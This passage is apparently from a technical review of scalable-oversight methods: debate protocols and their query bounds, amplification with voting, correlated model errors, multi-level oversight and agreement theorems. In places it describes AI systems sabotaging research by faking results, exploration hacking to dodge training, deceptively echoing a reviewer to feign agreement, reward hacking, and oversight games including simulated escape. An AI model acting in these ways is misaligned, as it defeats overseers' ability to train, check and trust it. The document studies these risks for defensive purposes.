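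This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in three ways: it holds for each question separately, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, and Bob can follow a fixed recipe that doesn't depend on Alice's strategy. He never has to know which sub-claims are false, so obfuscation gains Alice nothing beyond the chance that he misses. But true claims can still lose. If the rules cap sensitivity at 4, an honest Alice who relies on 50 of 99 papers loses, even if all 50 are sound, unless she can find another argument within that limit.

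### Why a better protocol would need a new assumption

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Consider any method that learns about human judgment only by querying it, and suppose that it reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false. If every level of the argument has sensitivity ρ or more, the method needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

queries. For the well-supported claim at depth 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.03 million, and the protocol's 4.8 million debates use one query each. A cleverer protocol could therefore save at most a factor of about five.

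The proof shows that there is a lie the method is likely to miss. When ρ is large, many different sets of errors would overturn the conclusion. For at least one of these sets, the probability that the method's m queries touch any part of it is at most m/ρ^d. If exactly the parts in that set were false, the method would nearly always get the same evidence as if they were true, and so give the same verdict. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole argument.

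The bound requires the parts at the bottom to all be different questions, since otherwise one query could settle many of them. It counts Bob's predictions of human answers together with the judge's real answers, so it applies to their total, not to human time alone. The 2023 protocol can use a single human judgment for the same argument, but then the debaters have to go through all 9 × 10¹⁹ parts.

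Theorems about single provers give stronger results because the checker can read the computation's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, though some weaker knowledge of how people judge might help. Their protocol hardly uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and they leave open whether he could exploit it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that it is realistic to assume, as debate does, two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their method uses a single prover and requires a computation whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the checker needs about 1/ε queries if the prover has limited computing power, or d/ε if it has unlimited power.

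The exponential growth remains, because ε describes the whole argument, and for a recursive argument it shrinks exponentially with depth. In the example with 66 of 99 papers at ten levels, errors in only (17/99)¹⁰ of the parts can overturn the conclusion, so 1/ε is about 45 million. That is more than the roughly one million for the sampling protocol, which concentrates on the papers that matter. The single prover also has to fix the entire computation in advance, whereas Alice can work out each level when the debate reaches it. An earlier impossibility result rules out any efficient single-prover method for computations that depend on every answer being right.

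### When the judge is wrong

Both recursive protocols of 2026 treat the human answer at the bottom as the truth. Suppose the judge errs at random 1% of the time. In a million debates at depth 10 with ρ = 4, an honest Alice loses about 10,000, and a lying Alice may lose only one more, so losing a debate is barely evidence of lying. Extra judges can fix this if their errors are independent. The majority of nine judges who each err 1% of the time is wrong about once in 80 million cases, but this requires nine times as many human judgments.

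Shared errors are much more serious. If judges all fall for the same misleading statistic, asking nine of them is no better than asking one. Stability limits the damage at each level, but only to a factor of ρ. If each answer at the bottom is wrong with probability e, and the errors may coincide in the worst possible way, the conclusion can be wrong with probability up to

ρ^d × e.

At depth 10 with ρ = 4, this bound is vacuous once e reaches one in a million. In the physics debates, the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident at the bottom of the debate, and Barnes and Christiano thought even that was probably unreasonable. The 2023 paper handles random variation in the judge's answers but leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

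Imperfect training can also leave Alice dishonest in the sampling protocol, because lying may lower her chance of winning a single debate by only ρ^(−d). If that is one in a million, training that comes within one in a million of her best win rate need not make her honest. Developers could run a million debates on each question and count any loss as a loss of the whole set. This would raise the penalty for lying to 63%, but it would take a million times as much computation.

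### What a deployed system would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else must be true before a developer could rely on such a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The case needs four claims: training has come close to equilibrium, an AI near equilibrium is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, that fraction stays small during use, and the setting can tolerate that many errors.

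The theorems above don't address one problem with the first claim. An AI might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never rewards them. For example, Bob might never use a class of counterarguments that he would rather people didn't learn about. Training would then look finished while α was still large. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether her reward drops, but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

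For the second claim, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts. Real judges are too slow for all of training, so an AI has to simulate them, and its errors add to theirs. Some truths, such as a sense of which experiments are promising, may have no step-by-step argument. Prover-estimator debate can also accept a false claim if Alice uses a word in different senses in different branches, because it never compares the branches. They based the sketch on that protocol when it still lacked a correct theorem. The sampling protocol now gives a firmer basis for the second claim, but it also follows only one branch at a time.

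The third claim relies on continuing to debate and retrain while the system is in use. The fourth depends on low stakes. In the sketch, the AI works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, sends out one research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks, and is then reset. Developers use the paper only if it passes every one of a series of debates. Because a bound on the error rate doesn't show where the errors fall, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does the maximum harm. If a single bad decision costs at most L, the total loss over T decisions is of order

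L × (delay × √T + ε × T),

where the delay is the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, a delay of 10 gives 1,100 L, or 11% of the worst possible loss. A delay of 100 gives 10,100 L, which is vacuous because 10,000 decisions can't cost more than 10,000 L.

If one decision could be catastrophic, L is too large for these figures to be useful, and retraining afterwards is too late. Buhl and colleagues have early ideas for that case, such as running debates on proposed actions before the AI takes them. Even for low stakes, they judge the argument not to be strong with current techniques.

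## Does error build up when a question is split among many copies of a model?

A debate saves effort by following one path through a tree of sub-claims. Amplification answers every question in the tree and combines the answers. Amplification doesn't rely on an opponent to find flaws, but each answer it adds could introduce an error. Voting among copies of the model can remove many of these errors, as long as the copies don't all make the same ones.

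### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train an AI on questions that no person can answer or check directly. In the amplification step, a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The distillation step trains the model to predict the combined answer directly from the question. The improved model then answers the subquestions in the next round.

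At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions people can answer alone. The model learns those answers, which lets the person handle slightly harder questions, and so on. The ideal behind this process is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

The case for amplification rests mostly on arguments rather than theorems. Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a question only has to help a little in each round, and that human organisations already outperform individuals. They don't prove that people can split important questions into easy ones, or that training comes close to HCH. Even if training does come close, HCH itself might not give trustworthy answers.

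Their experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The models needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to this program, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. These results give little evidence about whether people could split a question about, for example, transport policy. The theorems address only how often the combined answer is wrong when each part has a known error rate.

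### The tree without protection

Suppose each question splits into five, and this happens six times. The tree then has 5⁶ = 15,625 leaf questions at the bottom. If each leaf answer is wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999^15,625 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The union bound on the chance of at least one error is 15.6, and it is already vacuous at depth 5. A 99% chance of no errors would require a leaf error rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. These figures cover only errors at the leaves. Errors can also occur in splitting the 3,906 questions above them and combining the answers.

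Some questions are less fragile. If each conclusion follows from a majority of five sub-answers, and all five support it, the sensitivity ρ from the debate theorems is only 5/3. The failure probability at depth 6 is then at most (5/3)⁶ × 0.001, or 2.1%, even if the errors coincide in the worst possible way. An argument in which every step matters lacks this redundancy, so the redundancy has to come from another source.

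### Voting

Reliability amplification means combining several copies that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a person who turns destructive on one day in a million, where the goal is a group that does so on one day in a billion. According to the post, this is probably possible because a large group of sufficiently reliable copies will rarely contain more than one bad member.

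The group's maximum size depends on the failure rate. Among 15,625 copies that each fail with probability one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 1.6%, and the chance of two or more is 0.012%. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, about 16 of the copies would fail.

The simplest method is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent and each has probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability

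3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If copies err independently, a majority vote among three of them lowers an error rate of 0.01 to about 0.0003. A vote among three such majorities lowers it to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, though a single vote among all nine copies would lower it further. Voting helps only when each copy's error rate is below one half. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

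With three votes on each leaf, the chance that all 15,625 leaves of the tree are right rises from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 95%, and with five votes it rises to 99.98%.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a general version for T steps that each depend on the one before. Suppose the right answer at every step is more probable than any wrong one by at least γ, and there are at most A wrong answers. Then the whole chain is right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent votes per step is of order

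ln(AT/δ)/γ².

With ten possible wrong answers per step, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives 133 votes per step for 15,625 steps and 166 for a million. The number of votes per step therefore grows slowly with the number of steps. It grows much faster with ambiguity, because halving γ quadruples it.

### Voting between rounds of training

Amplification needs protection against errors in every round, because distillation adds new ones. If all five sub-answers must be right and distillation adds an error of η, one round without voting turns an error rate of ε into at most 5ε + η. If the model starts with an error rate of 0.001 and η is also 0.001, the bound reaches 0.78 after four rounds. After five it exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

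Now let three people each split the question, collect their own five sub-answers and vote on the result. If they fail independently, the new error rate is at most

3 × (5ε)² + η = 75ε² + η.

With η = 0.001, the bound settles at about 0.0011 however many rounds follow, but with η = 0.004 it keeps growing until it is vacuous. The threshold is η = 1/300. Each round takes 15 calls to the model, because distillation replaces the whole tree below with a single call. Without distillation, voting this way at every level would produce 15⁶ (about 11.4 million) leaf questions.

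Both sources of error appeared in the 2018 experiments. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. At each new depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct sub-answers.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the copies make errors independently. All copies of a distilled model have the same weights. If training has left the model with a false belief about some subquestion, every copy asked that subquestion gives the same wrong answer, and the error again grows about fivefold per round.

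### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

John von Neumann studied the same problem in the 1950s for circuits whose components sometimes fail. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through his solution, which builds three copies of a circuit and passes their outputs to a component that takes the majority. That component can fail too. If it gives the wrong output with probability g, and each copy errs with probability p, the result is wrong with probability

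g + (1 − 2g)(3p² − 2p³).

If the vote itself errs 1% of the time (g = 0.01), a vote among three copies that each err 10% of the time gives a wrong result 3.7% of the time. Repeating the process lowers this to about 1.03% but no further, because the result can't be more reliable than the final vote. Once g reaches 1/6, or about 17%, a vote among three never helps, whatever the copies' error rate p. Sun extends the analysis to larger votes and finds that the threshold rises to 23% with five copies and 30% with nine.

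Reliability also requires more depth and more components. A lower bound that Sun derives from earlier work by Evans and Schulman implies that a large circuit of three-input components, each wrong 10% of the time, must be about 68% deeper than a perfect one. If the components are wrong more than about 21% of the time, reliable computation is impossible for functions of many inputs. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) recounts that the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. It also finds that extra copies don't make its own networks more tolerant of systematic errors.

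When a model's answers are short and exact, ordinary software can count the votes, so g is close to zero. Systematic errors are the greater danger for AI.

### Errors that every copy makes

Let c be the fraction of questions on which all copies give the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions, suppose they err independently with probability p. A majority of three is then wrong with probability

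c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³).

More votes shrink the second term but do not change c. Suppose a model errs on 1% of questions and a tenth of those errors are common to all copies, so c = 0.001. Three votes reduce the error rate to 0.12%, and unlimited votes to 0.1%. On the tree with 15,625 leaves, unlimited voting gives a 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ chance of success, the same as a single copy with a 0.1% error rate.

| Shared error rate c | Chance that all 15,625 leaves are right, with unlimited votes |
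|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002% |
| 0.0001 | 21% |
| 0.00001 | 86% |
| 0.000001 | 98% |

Asking each leaf question a few more times takes little extra compute. Establishing that c is below one in a million is much harder, because repeated samples from the same model aren't enough and someone has to know the right answers.

An attacker can also cause shared errors deliberately, because a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. *Universality and security amplification* treats chance failures and situations that might make the copies fail as separate problems.

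### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked on one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone make a mistake within a few hundred moves.

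Each call to GPT-4.1 mini handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the next prompt. It made an error on around one in 1,000 steps, so without voting the chance of finishing would have been about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

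1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the steps, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used three, and the run finished without a mistake. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes for s steps grows as s × ln s. A puzzle with 30 disks and a billion moves would need a lead of only four by the same formula.

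This depends on giving each call only a few steps. If one call handles many steps, two correct samples have to match on all of them, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. At a 1% error rate per step, giving each call 1,000 steps would take about 23,000 times as much computation as giving it one.

Some errors did recur, although two test runs on the same 10,000 steps didn't show it. No step went wrong in both runs, but each run had only about ten errors, so a quarter of them could still have been shared. In the full run of a million steps, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. This happened on far more steps when the system accepted long or badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies removed many of the double errors but hardly changed the average error rate.

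One step took 18 votes to decide. In both wrong answers among the sample replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. But it gave different resulting positions, so the two counted as different answers and split the wrong vote. If the model had favoured a single wrong answer over the correct one on even one step, more votes would have made failure more likely.

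The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The model doesn't have to devise a strategy, every step is small and of the same kind, and the next call needs only a short list of positions. Each step also has only one right answer, so software can compare replies exactly and researchers can measure the error rate in advance. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, not insight. In a smaller experiment, copies of the model also voted on how to split multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

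### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using different models instead of copies of one should reduce shared errors. Recent measurements suggest that it doesn't reduce them by much.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

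Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine such votes carry as much information as

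9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent ones, and no number of similar models would exceed 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so c was at least that high for any vote among them. Some of these items are ones that people disagree about, but differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

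The vote can also do much worse than the floor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that, for 67 recent models on open-ended problems, correlations between pairs underestimate how often all the models fail together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The models almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question, including when the same science questions appeared in both formats.

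Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that check the same claims. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the rate of joint errors is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5% if they aren't. In tests of simple classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

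The formula implies that correlated errors weaken voting more when the models are highly reliable. When both error rates equal a small ε, the first term is ε² and the second is about rε, so voting reduces the error by a constant factor instead of squaring it. At ε = 0.01 and r = 0.26, two models are wrong together 0.27% of the time, so a majority of three can't have a lower error rate than that. If the errors were independent, the majority's error rate would be 0.03%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation in models that err much more often, so it might be lower for models this reliable.

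They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models confidently reject the true claim and accept the false one. Models trained to be consistent are more likely to fail in this way.

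When most errors are shared, letting one model think longer may be a better use of computing power than taking a vote among many copies. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a step on which a single attempt fails 16% of the time. Unlimited thinking lowers the failure rate to 8%, while unlimited votes lower it to 16% times the correlation between errors, so voting is better only when that correlation is below about 0.5.

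### Answers that can't be counted

Many questions that amplification is meant for have no single right answer. Suppose there are 100 possible research plans, 99 of them good and one harmful, and a model picks among them at random. Three copies will propose three different plans 97% of the time, leaving no majority. Choosing one of the three at random still leaves a 1% chance of picking the harmful plan.

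The copies could instead discuss the proposals and vote for those they approve of. This works if good copies can recognise a harmful plan more often than chance. Their judgment then replaces von Neumann's voting component, and the failure rate g is no longer close to zero. If the group misjudges 5% of the choices at random, the final decision can be at most 95% reliable, however good the individual proposals are. A harmful copy that is more capable than the others might also persuade them.

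Long plans are harder still, because a copy may choose its first step with a particular second step in mind. If the others approve the first step without understanding the rest of the plan, they depend on that one copy from then on, and voting can no longer correct it. The Hanoi run avoided this problem because the positions of the disks contained all the information needed to choose the next move.

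### Adding levels of oversight

In other proposals, each level consists of a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer at the next level. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the number of levels affects success. Every level has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each level. Adding levels increases the number of factors but makes each one larger, because the gap between neighbouring models is smaller.

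They measure the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point disadvantage means losing ten times for every win. The table shows the results of their formula for a total gap of 400 points, assuming that skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight rise equally fast with general ability. Each column assumes a different advantage for the overseer over an equally capable opponent.

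| Levels | No advantage | 400 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% | 96.1% |

Extra levels help only if the task favours the overseer, and beyond some point they hurt. Engels and colleagues estimated the actual advantages from four games between language models. With the best number of levels and a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 9.4% of the time in a simulated AI escape, 10.0% in detecting hidden backdoors in code and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. It succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, where a judge who guesses would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell as the gap grew.

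The product assumes that the levels succeed or fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real levels may not. With four levels that each succeed 85% of the time, the product is 52%, but the true chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 40% to 85%.

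## How does the cost of agreement grow with the number of agents and goals?

Overseers who make no mistakes can still disagree with each other, or with an AI, about how good an outcome is. A theorem from game theory, proved by Robert Aumann in 1976, suggests that talking should settle this. It applies to two people who reason by Bayes' rule from the same prior, which is the set of probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Once their estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has. The theorem doesn't limit how long they may have to talk before they agree.

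### Two agents with a shared prior

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson supplied a limit. Suppose Alice and Bob want to estimate a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a plan causes harm. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what the other has just announced. At some point within the first

1/(δε²)

messages, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 8,000 messages, whether they know ten facts each or ten billion. Exact agreement, by contrast, can require both of them to reveal everything they know.

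The proof tracks the average square of an estimate over all the situations the prior allows. Better-informed estimates are more spread out, so their average square is larger. After Alice states her estimate, Bob knows it, and the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

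A tighter bound cuts the number of messages needed by a factor of four. If the prior probability of harm is μ, the average square starts at μ² or more and can't exceed μ, so it rises by at most μ(1 − μ). This is never more than a quarter, so 2,000 messages are enough.

Announcing an exact estimate could take many bits, so Aaronson also analyses a version with two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low". The constant in that proof is 3,072, which he didn't try to optimise, and the bound becomes about 25 million messages. If they needed that many, Alice and Bob would send less data by telling each other everything, unless each knows more than about 3 megabytes of relevant facts.

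### When agreement means little

For rare events, the guarantee can hold before any messages are exchanged. If harm has a prior probability of 0.1%, each person's estimate exceeds 0.05 at most 2% of the time, because the estimates must average 0.1%. The two people therefore already agree to within 0.05 with probability at least 96%, so the theorem is vacuous for ε = δ = 0.05. Setting both to 0.0001 makes it informative again, but raises the upper bound to about a billion messages, even with the factor μ(1 − μ).

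Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose an AI knows which of two versions of a program it wrote, a reviewer knows which of two machines will run it, and the program fails exactly when the version and machine don't match. If all combinations are equally likely, both estimate a 50% chance of failure. They agree exactly, and exchanging estimates would teach them nothing, although their combined information determines whether the program will fail. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result leaves open the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

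*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action looks best until they agree. Reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a short conversation could solve. Agreement also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, because the reward it secures can shrink exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires.

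### Many agents, many goals

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the question to N agents, some human and some AI, and M goals. Each goal assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of a task. Every pair of agents must come within ε of each other on the expected value of every goal, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agents may start from different priors. Up to a constant, the number of messages needed is at most

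MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term counts the messages needed to reach a common prior. Each message may let an agent rule out some states, which can happen at most D − 1 times per agent for each goal. There are N agents, and up to about N messages may pass before one of them learns something new, so the total is at most about N²D messages per goal.

The second term is the number of messages Aaronson's protocol needs once the agents share a prior. His version for N agents takes order Ng²/(δε²) messages, where g is the largest number of links separating any two agents. Nayebi assumes the worst case, a ring, where g grows in proportion to N. To make all pairs agree on all M goals at once, the union bound requires replacing δ with δ/(MN²). But Nayebi quotes Aaronson's result with δ² where the original has δ, so the factor MN² is squared when it should appear only once. With the original formula,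 the second term would be M²N⁵/(ε²δ).

The table leaves out the first term and all constants, and sets ε = δ = 0.05. The third column gives a lower bound that Nayebi proves for every possible protocol.

| Agents | Goals | Lower bound (bits) | Nayebi's second term (messages) | With Aaronson's δ (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 20 million | 260,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 190 | 44 billion | 49 million |
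| 10 | 10 | 4,300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 100 | 4.3 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

In the first row, Aaronson's theorem for two agents needs only 8,000 messages. The general formula gives a much larger number because it allows for the worst network and for agreement among all pairs at once.

The first term is small when there are few states. For three agents, five goals and 1,000 states, it is 45,000 messages. But a task described by b bits of input can have 2ᵇ states, so each extra bit doubles the term. At 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, it exceeds the 44 billion in the table. At 100 bits it is 5.7 × 10³¹ messages, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ years to send at a billion messages a second.

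However, this part of the bound is vacuous. An agent that has narrowed its possibilities D − 1 times knows the exact state, so the first term allows enough messages for everyone to learn everything. The agents could share that knowledge much more quickly by telling each other which states they consider possible. Naming one state out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and naming the set of states an agent considers possible takes no more, because Nayebi assumes that everyone knows which sets are available. If each of the three agents told both others what it knew about all five tasks, they would send 3,000 bits in total. They would then have the same evidence, so any remaining disagreement could come only from their priors.

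### Which costs no protocol avoids

Nayebi's lower bound for all protocols is of order

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, with no dependence on D. It extends an example of Aaronson's in which Alice and Bob each hold a random number and want to estimate the average. Each has to send the leading digits of their number, and for ε = δ = 0.05 this takes at least three bits from each.

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows from this bound only if the number of values is astronomical. Ignoring the constant, three agents need about 39,000 bits (5 kilobytes) for a thousand goals, and about 5 × 10³¹ bits if each of 2¹⁰⁰ states needs its own goal. People may well have more values than they could list, but treating each state as a separate goal assumes that nothing learned about one state applies to another.

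Quadratic growth in N can't hold for large groups with a common prior if each pair only has to agree with probability 1 − δ separately. When agents share a prior and can all talk to one coordinator, g is 2, and by Aaronson's theorem each pair agrees to within ε after order N/(δε²) short messages per goal. For a large enough group, that is less than the quadratic lower bound.

The number of states enters only when Nayebi restricts the protocol. One restriction is that a single bit can change the probability of a message by at most a constant factor between any two states. The agents must also establish their common prior through a particular set of equations. The lower bound is then of order

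MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν is the distance between two agents' priors, found by adding up the differences in the probabilities they give to each state. For three agents, five goals, 2¹⁰⁰ states and ν = 0.1, this is about 6 × 10³⁰ bits. Nayebi argues that the restriction is realistic because people usually change their minds gradually. But it rules out a plain statement such as "the machine is running version 2", which excludes some states completely. The cost of 6 × 10³⁰ bits therefore comes from this style of conversation.

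Aaronson found a similar gap for two agents. In one family of problems, exchanging estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another. If Alice and Bob instead send blurred versions of their evidence, they need only two messages, whose length doesn't depend on ε. The best lower bound he could prove for all protocols grows only as log(1/ε), so the 8,000 messages don't show that agreement is inherently slow.

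### Agents with limited computing power

All these counts ignore the computation needed to work out an estimate. Aaronson also considers agents who can only evaluate the quantity in a given state and draw random states consistent with what either agent initially knew. To interpret Bob's message, Alice has to work out what he would have announced in each state she considers possible. That depends on how he would have interpreted her earlier messages, and so on back to the start. She builds a tree of samples with one level for each message, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of messages.

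Aaronson's agents aim to imitate ideal Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. For ε = δ = 1/2, his bound is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ (about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷) calls to the two subroutines, though it doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Aaronson expects better proofs to reduce the bound, and he notes that real agents can probably sample states that fit the conversation so far, which his proof doesn't allow.

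Nayebi's version for N agents has two terms, and both are exponential. The exponent of the first is N²D times a logarithmic factor. The second is

B^(9M²N⁷/(δε)²),

where B, the number of samples at each branching, is at least 40/ε and δ is the share of the failure probability allotted to this stage. For two agents, one goal, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.025, the second term alone is a number with about two billion digits. Nayebi's own example, which also requires the agents to pass for ideal Bayesians, has two agents, a common prior, one goal and ε = δ = 1/2. It needs about 10^(10^13.3) calls. Yet two agents who ignored their evidence and always answered "50%" would satisfy the agreement condition at once. Nearly all the cost comes from imitating perfect reasoning.

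These are upper bounds, so they don't show that agreement between real agents is this hard. Protocols that use sampling trees also have a lower bound. Agents whose priors differ by ν need on the order of 1/ν samples before they start talking, and Nayebi constructs a case in which ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states. With 20 states, that is about 500 million samples.

Nayebi takes this result to show that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits errors in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces. The construction shows that random sampling misses rare states, such as the harmful answer a model gives once in a million times. But it doesn't show that agreement to within ε requires many samples. If two priors differ by two parts in a billion, the expected value of a goal between 0 and 1 differs by no more than that before either agent sees any evidence. The samples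 are needed to detect a difference far smaller than any ordinary ε. That difference matters only if the rare state is enormously worse than the others, and then rescaling the goal to run from 0 to 1 puts all ordinary outcomes in a tiny part of the range.

### Different priors, honesty and noise

Aaronson's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Nayebi's. He argued that because people who share a prior can agree after few messages, the length of the conversation can't explain why people disagree, and attention should return to where their priors come from. Real arguments don't look like the ones in the theorem. Under the theorem, if Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050 and Alice announces 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, which few people expect when they enter an argument.

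Nayebi's upper bound is meant to cover agents with different priors, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some agent will soon receive a message that rules out a state, which is true if they share a prior. Suppose that neither Alice nor Bob has any private evidence about a plan, and that their priors give it a 20% and a 70% chance of causing harm. They learn nothing from each other's announcements, so under Bayes' rule neither estimate changes, however many messages they send. To agree, they would need new evidence or a willingness to compromise, and the theorem includes neither. Many disagreements about values may be of this kind.

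*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends Aaronson's result to estimates of several quantities at once, with bounds that depend on the desired accuracy and not on the complexity of the problem. In a comparison of frameworks, Nayebi lists it as needing no common prior and as suitable for agents with limited computing power, but not for noisy messages.

Noise is a minor problem for agents with unlimited computing power. If Alice and Bob add a small random error to each announcement, Aaronson's limit only doubles, to 2/(δε²), or 16,000 messages in the example. His simulation needs this noise because it hides small mistakes in the agents' estimates that would otherwise change their messages. Neither he nor Nayebi could make the proof work with uniform noise. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) also covers noisy communication, and bounds how far apart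 the agents' estimates can be when they are only approximately common knowledge.

Dishonesty is a much worse problem, because an AI that repeats the reviewer's estimate reaches perfect agreement after one message, and the reviewer learns nothing about its real estimate or what it will do. Every theorem in this family assumes honest messages. Nayebi defends this assumption by arguing that if alignment is hard for honest, perfectly rational agents, strategic misreporting can only make it harder. That argument supports the lower bounds but doesn't justify relying on the upper bounds when an AI may be deceptive.

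### Fewer goals and smaller task spaces

Nayebi mainly recommends agreeing on fewer values. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi suggested using a short list for each setting, such as the values relevant to a coding assistant, or a small set that nearly everyone accepts, such as the corrigibility goals described earlier.

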